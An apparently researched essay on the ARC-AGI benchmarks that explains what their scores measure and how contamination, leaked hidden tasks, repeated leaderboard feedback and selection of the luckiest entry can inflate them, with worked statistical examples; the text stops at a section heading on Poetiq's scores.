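# Abstraction or shortcuts: what scores on the ARC benchmarks measure, and how contamination can inflate them

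## What ARC asks of a solver and what its scores are meant to show

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that test whether a computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released it in 2019 as a test of general intelligence that both machines and people could take. It is now a series of three benchmarks called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) maintains the series and runs prize contests on it. For about five years, AI systems did badly on puzzles that people found easy. The best systems now solve more than 90% of the tasks in the first two versions, and researchers disagree about how much those scores reflect general reasoning.

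### One task from start to finish

An ARC task consists of coloured rectangular grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. Each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid. Every task has at least two pairs, and the median is three, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*. The solver must then produce the output grid for one or more test inputs.

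*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a simple public task, a85d4709. Every input is a 3 by 3 grid, black except for one grey cell in each row. Each row of the output is a single colour, determined by the position of the grey cell in that row of the input: red for left, yellow for middle, green for right. With colours written as digits, the row 0 0 5 becomes 3 3 3. The solver has to infer from the demonstrations that rows matter and that grey is a marker. If the grey cells in a new grid are on the right, on the left and in the middle, from top to bottom, the correct answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

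A solver gets two attempts per test input, and one of them must match the correct grid in size and in every cell, with no partial credit. Blind guessing is hopeless, since there are a billion ways to colour even a 3 by 3 grid. Partial understanding improves the odds considerably. If a solver noticed only that every row of a 3 by 3 output is solid red, yellow or green, it would have 27 candidate grids, and two guesses would include the right one about 7% of the time.

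The standard exact-match score also tests only one use of a rule. Beger and colleagues argue that a person who has grasped the rule could also state it, pick out examples that break it and repair them.

The tasks require no language or facts about the world. Their designers assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge: the idea of an object, basic topology, elementary arithmetic and similar notions that children typically have before the age of four. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two to ten untrained members of the public attempted each task in the second version, and at least two of them solved it. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of version 2 therefore means that some people solved each task, not that the average person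 would score 100%.

### Skill, practice and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains the reasoning behind this design. Chollet argued that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks and mistook it for intelligence. His main example was chess. People learn chess using abilities that also serve for many other things, so a person's skill at chess is good evidence of those abilities. In the 1970s, many expected that a machine would need the same abilities to play chess. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and what its builders had learned applied to little besides similar board games.

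Chollet says a developer can give a machine skill in two ways: by writing knowledge of the task into the program, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data, which he calls experience. He illustrates the second with a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation with the response for the nearest stored one. Given enough samples, such a table could master any video game, but it would barely generalise, and more data would not change that. His real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

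He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, over some stated range of tasks. Stripped of its weights, his formula is an average over those tasks of

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much of the solution the training does not already cover. Two systems with the same score can then differ enormously in intelligence, if one of them needed far more built-in knowledge or far more practice to get there.

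The test tasks must therefore be new to the developer as well as to the system. Otherwise the developer can solve the puzzles and put the solution into the program, as programmers have done with human IQ tests since the 1960s. ARC is Chollet's attempt to hold priors and experience roughly fixed. Core Knowledge sets the priors at a level that people and machines can share, the demonstrations are meant to supply nearly all the relevant experience, and each task has its own logic, so that practice on one should not reveal how to solve another. ARC Prize still lists as a core principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be, so it keeps some of the tasks unpublished.

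*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. A test of one manifestation is still worth having. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more damaging objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class of puzzle. ARC tasks do share a format and a small stock of basic notions, and a developer can prepare for those even if every individual rule is new. Chollet's own theory leaves room for this objection, because he holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. ARC scores are direct evidence of performance on grid puzzles, and any broader conclusion needs further support.

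### Why contamination affects the meaning of a score

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can make the score too high. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 hidden tasks right, but 20 of those 80 answers had leaked into its training data. An auditor who knew which tasks had leaked could easily correct the score by removing those 20 tasks, which leaves 60 correct out of 80, or 75%.

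Now suppose that nothing leaked, but the developer trained the system on a vast number of similar puzzles. One collection that contestants used in 2024 holds 400,000 ARC-like tasks. The system again gets 80 out of 100 and would do about as well on a fresh batch of the same kind, so 80% is a correct measure of its skill. In Chollet's formula, however, the experience term has grown and the generalisation difficulty has shrunk, so the same 80% is much weaker evidence of intelligence. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. They claim that it now affects the first two versions of ARC, "accidentally or intentionally", but admit they cannot say by how much.

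It is also unclear how much practice is legitimate. The Foundation publishes training tasks so that solvers can learn the format and the Core Knowledge they will need, so some familiarity is part of the design. But leaderboard entries include only the cost of a system's run, not how much practice preceded it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots accuracy against dollars per task and describes the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey takes this cost comparison as support for Chollet's definition, which seems too quick. The price of running a model on a task reflects the computing it uses at that moment, whereas Chollet's denominator contains everything the model and its developers knew beforehand. A model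 can be very cheap to run because it has already had an enormous amount of practice.

### Three versions and the rise in scores

ARC-AGI-1 is the original 2019 set and uses the format described above. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced on 24 March 2025, keeps that format but has more complex tasks. ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026 and replaces the static grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

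The most important scores are the verified ones, which the ARC Prize Foundation measures itself on hidden tasks. Developers also publish their own scores, but the Foundation warns that these differ in task choice and prompting, among other things, and are not comparable with one another.

Progress on version 1 was slow at first. The winner of the 2020 contest reached about 20% with a brute-force search through possible programs, and no entry based on deep learning got above 1%. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers gave it the puzzles directly as prompts. The contest record had reached 33% by the end of 2023, and it rose to 55.5% during 2024. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists the December 2024 scores of OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview as 75% with a small computing budget and 87% with a larger one (many accounts round these up to 76% and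 88%).

Scores fell again at first on version 2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% as the best verified result for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system that added software to Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to ARC Prize's results page *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on version 2.

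These scores are not all directly comparable, because contest entries run offline on a strict computing budget, worth about $10 per entry in 2024, while the commercial models run on their developers' own machines and face a different set of hidden tasks. Version 1 also now barely distinguishes strong models. On ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scores 89.0% on version 1 at two cents a task, 8.5 points behind Claude Opus 5. On version 2 it scores 61.4%, 29 points behind.

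The Foundation has never treated a high score as proof of general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a way of measuring the remaining gap. On that view, a low score is more informative than a high one because it reveals something people do easily and machines cannot yet do. A high score shows that one such gap has closed but does not show how the system closed it.

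### Four explanations of a high score

On its version 1 page, the Foundation calls the o3-preview result a step-change in AI's ability to generalise. In its January 2026 report, it also credits reasoning models with genuine progress, but adds that training on ARC-like data now helps them on the hidden tasks. Both claims can be true, because a score is a count of correct grids and a solver can reach a correct grid in several ways. The grey-cell task is simple enough to show four of them.

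The model may have memorised the answer. Task a85d4709 has been on the internet with its solution for years, and a model whose training data included it could reproduce the output grid without using the demonstrations. Moving the grey cells in the test input would reveal this, because the memorised grid would no longer be correct.

Familiarity with the kind of task is harder to detect. A model may never have seen this puzzle but have trained on thousands in which a marker cell selects a colour. It still has to do a modest amount of real inference to learn from the demonstrations which position goes with which colour. But it can choose from rules it already has, while a solver new to such puzzles would have to think of the rule. Keeping the test tasks hidden does little to prevent this advantage, because it carries over to any unseen puzzle of a similar style.

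A shortcut is a rule that fits the demonstrations through some incidental feature but would fail on other instances of the intended concept. When each row has three cells and exactly one is grey, only three different rows are possible. A solver could look up each row in a three-entry table without representing position at all. The table gives the right answer on every 3 by 3 grid but fails on wider ones.

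Whether that counts against the solver depends on what the designer intended. RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's set of programs for generating new examples of ARC tasks, extends this task to wider grids divided into three regions. Beger and colleagues point out that this extension fits the demonstrations, but that a solver would have little reason to infer it from them. Calling a solution a shortcut therefore requires an explicit statement of the intended concept, which the demonstrations alone do not provide.

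Finally, the solver may have found the intended abstraction, which is that the marker's position determines the colour of its row. Chollet hoped a high score would support this explanation.

More than one of these explanations can apply to a single score, and even to a single task. A model may suspect from long practice that a marker selects a colour, then correctly work out the details from the demonstrations. It has found the intended rule, but with help that a person seeing ARC for the first time would not have. Practice can equally suggest a shortcut that happened to work on earlier puzzles. Keeping the test tasks secret rules out memorised answers for as long as they stay secret, but it does not help distinguish between the other three explanations.

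## How the hidden tasks are kept secret and how they can leak

ARC Prize publishes some of each version's tasks with their answers and holds back the rest in two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private. Anyone may train and test on the public set. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to companies' APIs when it measures verified scores, so those tasks could leak. It reserves the private set for the offline contest and never sends it to an outside company.

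| | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Version 2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The number of training tasks for version 2 comes from its data repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, and includes some tasks from version 1. The figure of 400 sometimes given for version 2 belongs to version 1. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives it in a history of the older benchmark. For version 3, the blogger ddxgz counts 135 games across the three sets in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 55 are in the semi-private set.

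Being unique does not protect a task that has leaked, although *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on version 3, argues that memorisation is ruled out because every version 1 task is unique.

For version 2, Chollet and colleagues tried to keep the public tasks from revealing the hidden ones. Reviewers compared the candidate tasks and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve, so that the final tasks did not overlap. The team put new tasks in the hidden sets where possible and left already public tasks public. They matched the three evaluation sets for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets.

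Members of the public have also seen the hidden tasks, because 407 people tried out candidate tasks in supervised sessions. This is probably a small risk. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that people have limited memories and are unlikely to spread test questions widely. Testing a commercial model carries more risk, because the tester has to send the full question to the model's owner with every call, and the owner can store it.

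### The offline contest

A private task never leaves the machines of Kaggle, the platform that hosts the contest. Contestants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks. In 2024, a program had one graphics processor, up to 12 hours and no internet connection, so it could read the tasks but not send them out. Its developers received only a score. ARC Prize rates the chance of leakage by this route as close to zero.

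Contestants must also publish their code to win a prize, which lets others check it for hard-coded answers. Chollet and colleagues report that MindsAI, the team with the highest score in 2024, chose not to publish its code and was therefore ineligible.

In version 2, Kaggle also holds the semi-private tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, these tasks determine the standings during the contest, and the private tasks determine the final leaderboard. The semi-private tasks can therefore leak both through AI companies, which receive the tasks themselves, and through contestants, who receive a long series of scores on them.

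### Testing through a company's interface

When ARC Prize tests a commercial model on version 1 or 2, it sends each semi-private task to the company's servers and gets back an answer grid. The company receives the demonstration pairs and the test input but not the correct output. If it kept the task, it would still have to work out the answer before training a model on the task. This obstacle is smaller than it once was, and is now minor, because the best model in ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, solves 95.8% of version 2.

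The main safeguard is a zero-data-retention agreement, which forbids a company from storing the tasks after its model has answered them. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires this agreement with every company whose model ARC Prize tests. The policy doesn't include inspection of the company's servers, so the safeguard depends on the company keeping its word and its engineers making no mistakes. ARC Prize acknowledges that limited leakage is possible over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

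Several smaller rules limit the exposure further. Models get no tools by default, and ARC Prize specifically leaves web search off because a model might put part of a hidden task into a search query. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once. It also tells companies not to use the test as a development tool, which they could do if they could request a new score after each change to a model. A run may cost no more than $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit on version 3, and ARC Prize responded by announcing a spending limit for each game.

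One rule excludes commercial interfaces that earn less than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make generally useful models, so it has less reason to fit one to a benchmark. This argument is partly convincing, but large companies also use ARC scores to promote their models. OpenAI featured version 1 as its leading benchmark when it presented o3-preview in December 2024.

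Independent developers can apply for verification too, usually with a program that calls someone else's model. The program, like the model, could leak the hidden tasks, so ARC Prize audits its code to check that it does not log sensitive information or contact unknown services. Any outside code the program uses must be public. ARC Prize's staff then open the program on Kaggle, swap in the hidden tasks and run it with their own accounts. Internet access is allowed, but they rarely accept a program that would send the tasks to a service they do not trust.

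If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates. Its board, advised by a panel of three academics, can remove the score, announce that it was invalid and bar the offender, permanently if necessary. These penalties would hurt a company that had advertised its score. But they deter only cheating that ARC Prize has some chance of noticing, and if a company trained on a stored task, the only evidence outside its own servers would be a better score.

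The number of recipients also grows with every new model. Between 9 June and 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed version 2 scores for 38 releases from 14 companies. For each listing, the same 120 tasks went through the company's interface at least once, and often more than once, because ARC Prize commonly tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort. One careless recipient would be enough for a leak. ARC Prize's other main defence is to release a new version about once a year, so that the scores people care about come from less exposed tasks. It also watches the difference between public and semi-private scores for signs of trouble.

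When questions are hidden, outsiders cannot check them for errors or bias, and they have to trust an organisation that may have an interest in the outcome. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing everything about how the test works and why its results should be believed. ARC Prize comes fairly close to this. It publishes its testing code and the models' answers to the public tasks. It accepts money from AI companies whose models it tests, but it discloses its donors and says that they get no privileged access to hidden tasks.

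### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the retention rule kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the verified leaderboard. Anthropic had released the model with a policy that let the company retain all traffic for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. ARC Prize declined to test the model on those terms, but said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

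ARC Prize had good reason to refuse, even though keeping data for 30 days to catch hackers is different from training on it and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted the puzzles. ARC Prize would have had to trust everyone with access to the stored data for a month, and it needed the same tasks to test every later model. It would also have been hard to make an exception for Anthropic and refuse one to its competitors.

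ARC Prize eventually tested Claude Fable 5. Its results page now lists the model at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2, with no score for version 3. ARC Prize does not say there when it ran the tests or what terms it agreed with Anthropic. The entry is dated 9 June, which seems to be the model's release date.

A change in Anthropic's policy may have settled the matter. Other customers had also objected to the 30-day rule, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the arrangement, which was due to reach business customers that autumn. This arrangement would have let ARC Prize keep the records of its own test. However, Constellation Research does not mention ARC, and Anthropic could equally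 have made a private exception.

### What a returned score gives away

Hidden tasks can also influence a system whose developers never see them, because the developers see its score. Suppose a contestant adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns, and the score on 100 hidden tasks rises from 40 to 42. The contestant has learned that the hidden set probably contains a couple of symmetry tasks that the old program failed, so more work on symmetry looks worthwhile. If a routine for counting objects doesn't change the score, the contestant may drop it, even though it would have helped on another set of tasks.

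Version 1 was badly exposed to leaks through repeated scoring. Its 100 private tasks did not change between 2019 and 2024, and all four contests in that period used them to give contestants scores during the contest. Chollet and colleagues see a significant risk of overfitting, because each score can reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks. They estimate that contestants received on the order of 10,000 scores. That looks low, since they also report 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some of those presumably crashed and returned no score.

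ARC Prize asks developers not to modify a program repeatedly while using its score on the public evaluation tasks as feedback. But a contest leaderboard encourages this practice with the hidden tasks.

A simplified example shows how quickly the effect can build up. Suppose a solver has a true skill of 50%, meaning that it would solve half of an endless supply of similar tasks, and that it also solves 50 of the 100 hidden ones. Its developer submits a series of changes, each of which reverses the result on two random hidden tasks, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, without affecting true skill. About a quarter of the early changes will turn two failures into successes. If the developer keeps only those, the score will reach about 60 after 24 entries and about 75 after 100, while true skill stays at 50%.

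Real changes are usually more useful than the ones in this model, and a sensible contestant also tests them on public tasks. But the model shows that adaptive reuse of a test set is dangerous because each new entry builds on the last one that scored well by luck, so the gains from luck add up.

One remedy is to make the feedback less predictable. Truong and colleagues review economic models of people who adjust their behaviour to a scoring rule. In one, by Braverman and Garg (2020), the best achievable balance between accurate scoring and wasted effort requires some randomness in the scores. For a benchmark, this could mean drawing different hidden tasks for each submission. The same program might then get two different scores, so a contestant would find it harder to tell whether a two-point gain reflected a real improvement. Truong and colleagues caution that such results depend on each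 model's assumptions. The approach also needs a much larger stock of tasks than ARC has, since version 2 uses a fixed set of 120 for its standings.

### The luck of the best entry

A winning score can be too high even if nobody learns anything from the feedback. Suppose that 1,000 entries all have a true skill of 50%, and that each has an independent 50% chance on each of 100 hidden tasks. The average score will be close to 50. Individual scores will vary around it with a standard deviation of

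√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring entry will therefore score about 66, even though it is no better than the other 999 and its expected score on a fresh set of tasks is 50.

Assuming that entries succeed or fail independently is a strong assumption, since in practice they tend to fail on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every current method, and contestants also copy from one another. Participants in the 2024 contest publicly shared hundreds of their programs, and ARC Prize's guide describes combining existing public solutions as a standard approach. If 1,000 programs were identical, they would all get the same score, and choosing the best one would not raise it.

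Between these extremes, write *r* for the correlation between the errors of any two entries. Part of each entry's luck is then common to the whole field, and only the rest can put one entry ahead of another. The expected excess of the best score becomes approximately

*m* × 5 × √(1 − *r*) points,

where *m* is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, 3.24 for 1,000 entries.

| Entries | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.9 |
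|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 19 points | 6 points |

The number of entries matters less than one might expect, because the first ten cause much of the damage. Correlation between entries matters a great deal, but it does not make their scores accurate. If the 100 tasks happen to suit the methods popular at the time, every entry will score too high, and comparing the entries with one another will not reveal the error.

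The 2020 contest gives a rough idea of how correlated ARC entries can be. The best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, and all the entries together solved 49%. Three independent solvers that each solved 20% would be expected to reach the same total, since 1 − 0.8³ is about 0.49. The comparison is loose because most entries were weaker than the winner, but if the entries' errors had been independent, together they would have solved far more tasks. Almost all the successful entries used some form of brute-force program search, which helps explain why they failed on the same tasks.

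Assuming equal skill also exaggerates the problem, because when some entries are really better than others, part of the top scorer's lead usually comes from skill. If true skill varied across the 1,000 entries with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors were independent, the winner's expected excess would fall from 16 points to about 7.

Luck of this kind cannot account for the rise in the top score on version 1 from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Even if 17,789 entries had a true skill of 33% and independent errors, the best score would be only about 20 points too high. The errors were certainly not independent, which would make the effect smaller. But this calculation doesn't include whatever contestants gained by gradually adapting their programs to the 100 tasks, and that gain could be larger.

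The semi-private set offers a partial check on that, because it played no part in the Kaggle standings for version 1. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private tasks, scored 56% on the semi-private ones in results Chollet and colleagues published later. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. If years of feedback had tuned these programs closely to the private tasks, both should have scored clearly lower on the semi-private set, and neither did. But the check is weak. With 100 tasks in each set, chance alone produces differences of around 6 or 7 points, and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so an inflation of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

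### A separate final set

After the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues proposed using one hidden set for the standings during the contest and another for the final result. In the example with 1,000 equal entries, the organisers would pick the entry that scored 66 on the first set and run it once on the second. Its luck on the first set would not carry over to the second, so its expected score would be 50, which is correct. Gains from gradually adapting a program to the first set would not carry over either, except where the changes improved the program in general.

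The two-set arrangement works only if nobody sees a score on the final set before the choice is made. ARC Prize adopted it for version 2, and the contest needed it. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues. They had also wanted both sets to be larger, but increasing them from 100 tasks to 120 only reduces the standard deviation for a solver with a true skill of 50% from 5 points to 4.6.

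Some selection remains because the contest also ranks the finalists by their scores on the private set and announces the highest. Contestants could not tune their programs to those tasks, but the winning score is still the highest of several that each depend partly on chance. The effect is probably small for 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. If all four had a true skill of 90% and independent errors, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average.

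## What the gap between public and hidden scores can show

The most common check for contamination is to compare a system's scores on public and hidden tasks. A system that has memorised some of the published answers should do better on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the organisation tested o3-preview on both public and semi-private tasks, using the semi-private ones to reveal overfitting.

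Comparing public and hidden scores takes little effort and requires no access to the training data. But chance and differences in difficulty between the sets also produce gaps, and with sets as small as ARC's, these gaps can be as large as those that memorisation would cause.

### How memorised answers produce a gap

Suppose a system has memorised a share *c* of the public tasks. It solves unseen tasks with accuracy *g* and memorised ones with accuracy *m*, which may be below 100% because recall is imperfect. The memorised tasks contribute *cm* to its public score and the rest contribute (1 − *c*)*g*, so the score is

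*S* = (1 − *c*)*g* + *cm*.

With *g* = 50%, *m* = 95% and *c* = 30%, the unseen tasks contribute 35 points and the memorised ones 28.5, for a total score of 63.5%.

If the hidden tasks are equally hard and none have leaked, the system's expected score on them is simply *g*, or 50%. The gap is then

*S* − *g* = *c*(*m* − *g*),

and solving for *c* gives

*c* = gap ÷ (*m* − *g*).

Here that is 13.5 ÷ 45, or the 30% we started with. An outsider, however, sees the two scores but not *m*. If the system recalls memorised answers perfectly, a gap of 13.5 points means it has memorised 27% of the public tasks. If it gets only 70% of the memorised tasks right, the same gap means it has memorised 68% of the public tasks. Someone who only wants to know how good the system is can ignore *c* and use the hidden score.

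The formula also assumes that the memorised tasks are as hard as the rest, but they may be easier. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, points out that easy test items are plausibly shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. If the system would have solved 80% of its memorised tasks anyway, memorising 30% of the public set adds only 0.3 × (95 − 80) = 4.5 points.

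Practice on ARC-like puzzles can raise the public and hidden scores together, in which case there may be no gap between them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one of them.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Take an uncontaminated system with a true accuracy of 50% on version 2, and treat the public evaluation set and the semi-private set, with 120 tasks each, as independent random draws from the same large pool. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The standard error of the difference between them is

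√(0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 points. A clean system will therefore show a gap of more than 3 points, in one direction or the other, about 64% of the time. The error shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, but not fast enough to make a 3-point gap meaningful.

| True accuracy | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap above 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 points | 64% |
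| 80% | 5.2 points | 56% |
| 90% | 3.9 points | 44% |
| 95% | 2.8 points | 29% |

At 50% accuracy, the threshold for the gap would have to be about 12.7 points for clean systems to exceed it only 5% of the time. The check would then catch the system that had memorised 30% of the public tasks only about 55% of the time. To use a 3-point threshold with the same 5% rate of false alarms, ARC Prize would need about 2,100 tasks in each set.

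These figures are somewhat too pessimistic for version 2, because ARC Prize matched its sets for difficulty instead of drawing them independently. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each task in the easier half and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. With independent draws, one set might contain more of the easier tasks. If the organisers put exactly 60 tasks of each kind in both sets, that source of error disappears and the standard error falls from 6.5 points to 3.9. A clean system's two scores would still differ by more than 3 points about 44% of the time.

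Matching the sets by average human accuracy reduces the error only to the extent that people and AI systems find the same tasks hard, and how much it helps in practice is unknown. Averaging several runs, which ARC Prize does not do, would remove random variation between runs but not chance differences between the tasks in each set.

### The tolerances ARC Prize applies

ARC Prize considers the gap when deciding whether to accept a new score from an independent developer. In 2024 it had a single rule that a score was overfit if the gap exceeded 10 points, according to Chollet and colleagues' report on that year's contest. Its testing policy now sets a separate tolerance for each version of the benchmark, because the difference in difficulty between the public and hidden sets varies by version.

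| | Difficulty of the public tasks | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Easier than semi-private | 10 points |
| Version 2 | Closely matched | 3 points |
| Version 3 | Harder than semi-private | 15 points |

The version 2 tolerance looks much too strict. If ARC Prize applied it literally, 64% of clean systems with 50% accuracy would fail, assuming independent draws, compared with 96% of systems that had also memorised 30% of the public tasks. Failing is therefore only weak evidence of contamination. Passing is more informative, because about 36% of the clean systems would pass but only about 4% of the contaminated ones.

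The 10-point tolerance is more reasonable on version 1. With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 5.6 points at 50% accuracy. An uncontaminated system would exceed the tolerance about 7% of the time if the sets were equally hard, and about 19% of the time if the public tasks were 5 points easier. However, the tolerance is the same in both directions even though ARC Prize expects the public score to be higher, so a program that scored 9 points lower on the public tasks would pass. It would make more sense to measure the deviation from the expected gap than from zero.

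ARC Prize has described version 3's public games as both easier and harder than the hidden ones. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones, by design. The current policy says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and does not explain the change. If a system scores the same on public and hidden games, it may have had help with the public games if those are harder, or with the hidden games if the public ones are easier.

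### The easier public set of version 1

ARC Prize had intended all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. It discovered the mismatch on version 1 in 2024, when it introduced the semi-private set and ran several existing systems on it. The table combines those results, from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, with the end-of-year figures from Chollet and colleagues.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
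|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020 contest winner) | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| MIT and Cornell team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |

Seven of the eight systems did better on the public tasks. ARC Prize suggested four possible causes: the small number of tasks, contamination of the models, solutions overfitted to the public examples, and a lack of calibration, since the public set was written first. ARC Prize did not know which was responsible.

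The gap between icecuber's public and hidden scores is almost five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Contamination of a language model can't explain it, because icecuber is a brute-force search program with no language model. Either the public tasks suited its search better, or its author, who could study those tasks while writing it, fitted the program to them, or both.

Greenblatt's result, however, suggests that the public set is not much easier for every method. His program asks GPT-4o to write and revise thousands of small Python programs for each task. GPT-4o would be expected to be contaminated, since ARC Prize noted that many leading models had trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, which includes the public answers. Yet his program did no better on the public tasks. The standard error of the gap between his scores is about 5.5 points, so a true gap of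 5 points is plausible, but one of 20 is not. How much easier the public set is seems to depend on the method, so no single number can correct every version 1 score.

The MIT and Cornell system, which relied on test-time training, broke the 10-point rule that Chollet and colleagues state in the same report. ARC Prize accepted the hidden score anyway, and its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* presents the 47.5% as a verified result and one of the two best of the year. That seems fair, since a large gap is a reason to distrust the public score but not, by itself, the hidden one.

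### Correcting for difficulty with other systems

Comparing a system's gap with other systems' gaps is more informative than checking whether a gap exists. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. A group of reference models is run on both the suspect benchmark and a comparable one, and a curve is fitted that predicts a model's score on the suspect benchmark from its score on the comparison benchmark. The curve accounts for any difference in difficulty. The estimated inflation is the amount by which the suspect model beats its prediction, and repeated resampling of the models and questions shows how easily chance could have produced it. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, which predicts 37% on the suspect one. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

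The table above allows a crude version of this correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored 14% and 18% on the semi-private tasks, and both scored 21% on the public ones. With 17% on the semi-private tasks, icecuber should therefore score about 21% on the public ones, but it scored 39%, an excess of 18 points. Interpolating between Greenblatt and Berman predicts a public score of about 49% for the MIT and Cornell system, which scored about 14 points higher. Both systems still stand out after the correction, although a curve based on a couple of neighbouring systems is very rough.

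Dekoninck and colleagues had much more data, with 20 reference models and up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. To check their test, they deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. When they used newly generated questions of the same kind for comparison, the test flagged 98% of the contaminated models, while the best earlier method flagged 71%. The test would do worse with 120 ARC tasks.

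Using other AI models as the reference can also hide memorisation. If all of them have memorised some public ARC tasks, the curve includes their average advantage, and only a model that has memorised more than its peers will stand out. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this because it makes false accusations less likely. *Excess Separability* recommends reference models that are older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data. On ARC, this mostly leaves models that solve too few tasks to show which of two sets is harder. In May 2025, shortly after version 2 was released, the best systems that Chollet and colleagues list scored 3% on it, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as probable noise.

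Human results avoid this problem because the volunteers who tried the version 2 tasks had not trained on the answers. But these results measure what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for machines. Even two machine methods can differ widely, as icecuber and Greenblatt's program illustrate.

### Poetiq's public and verified scores

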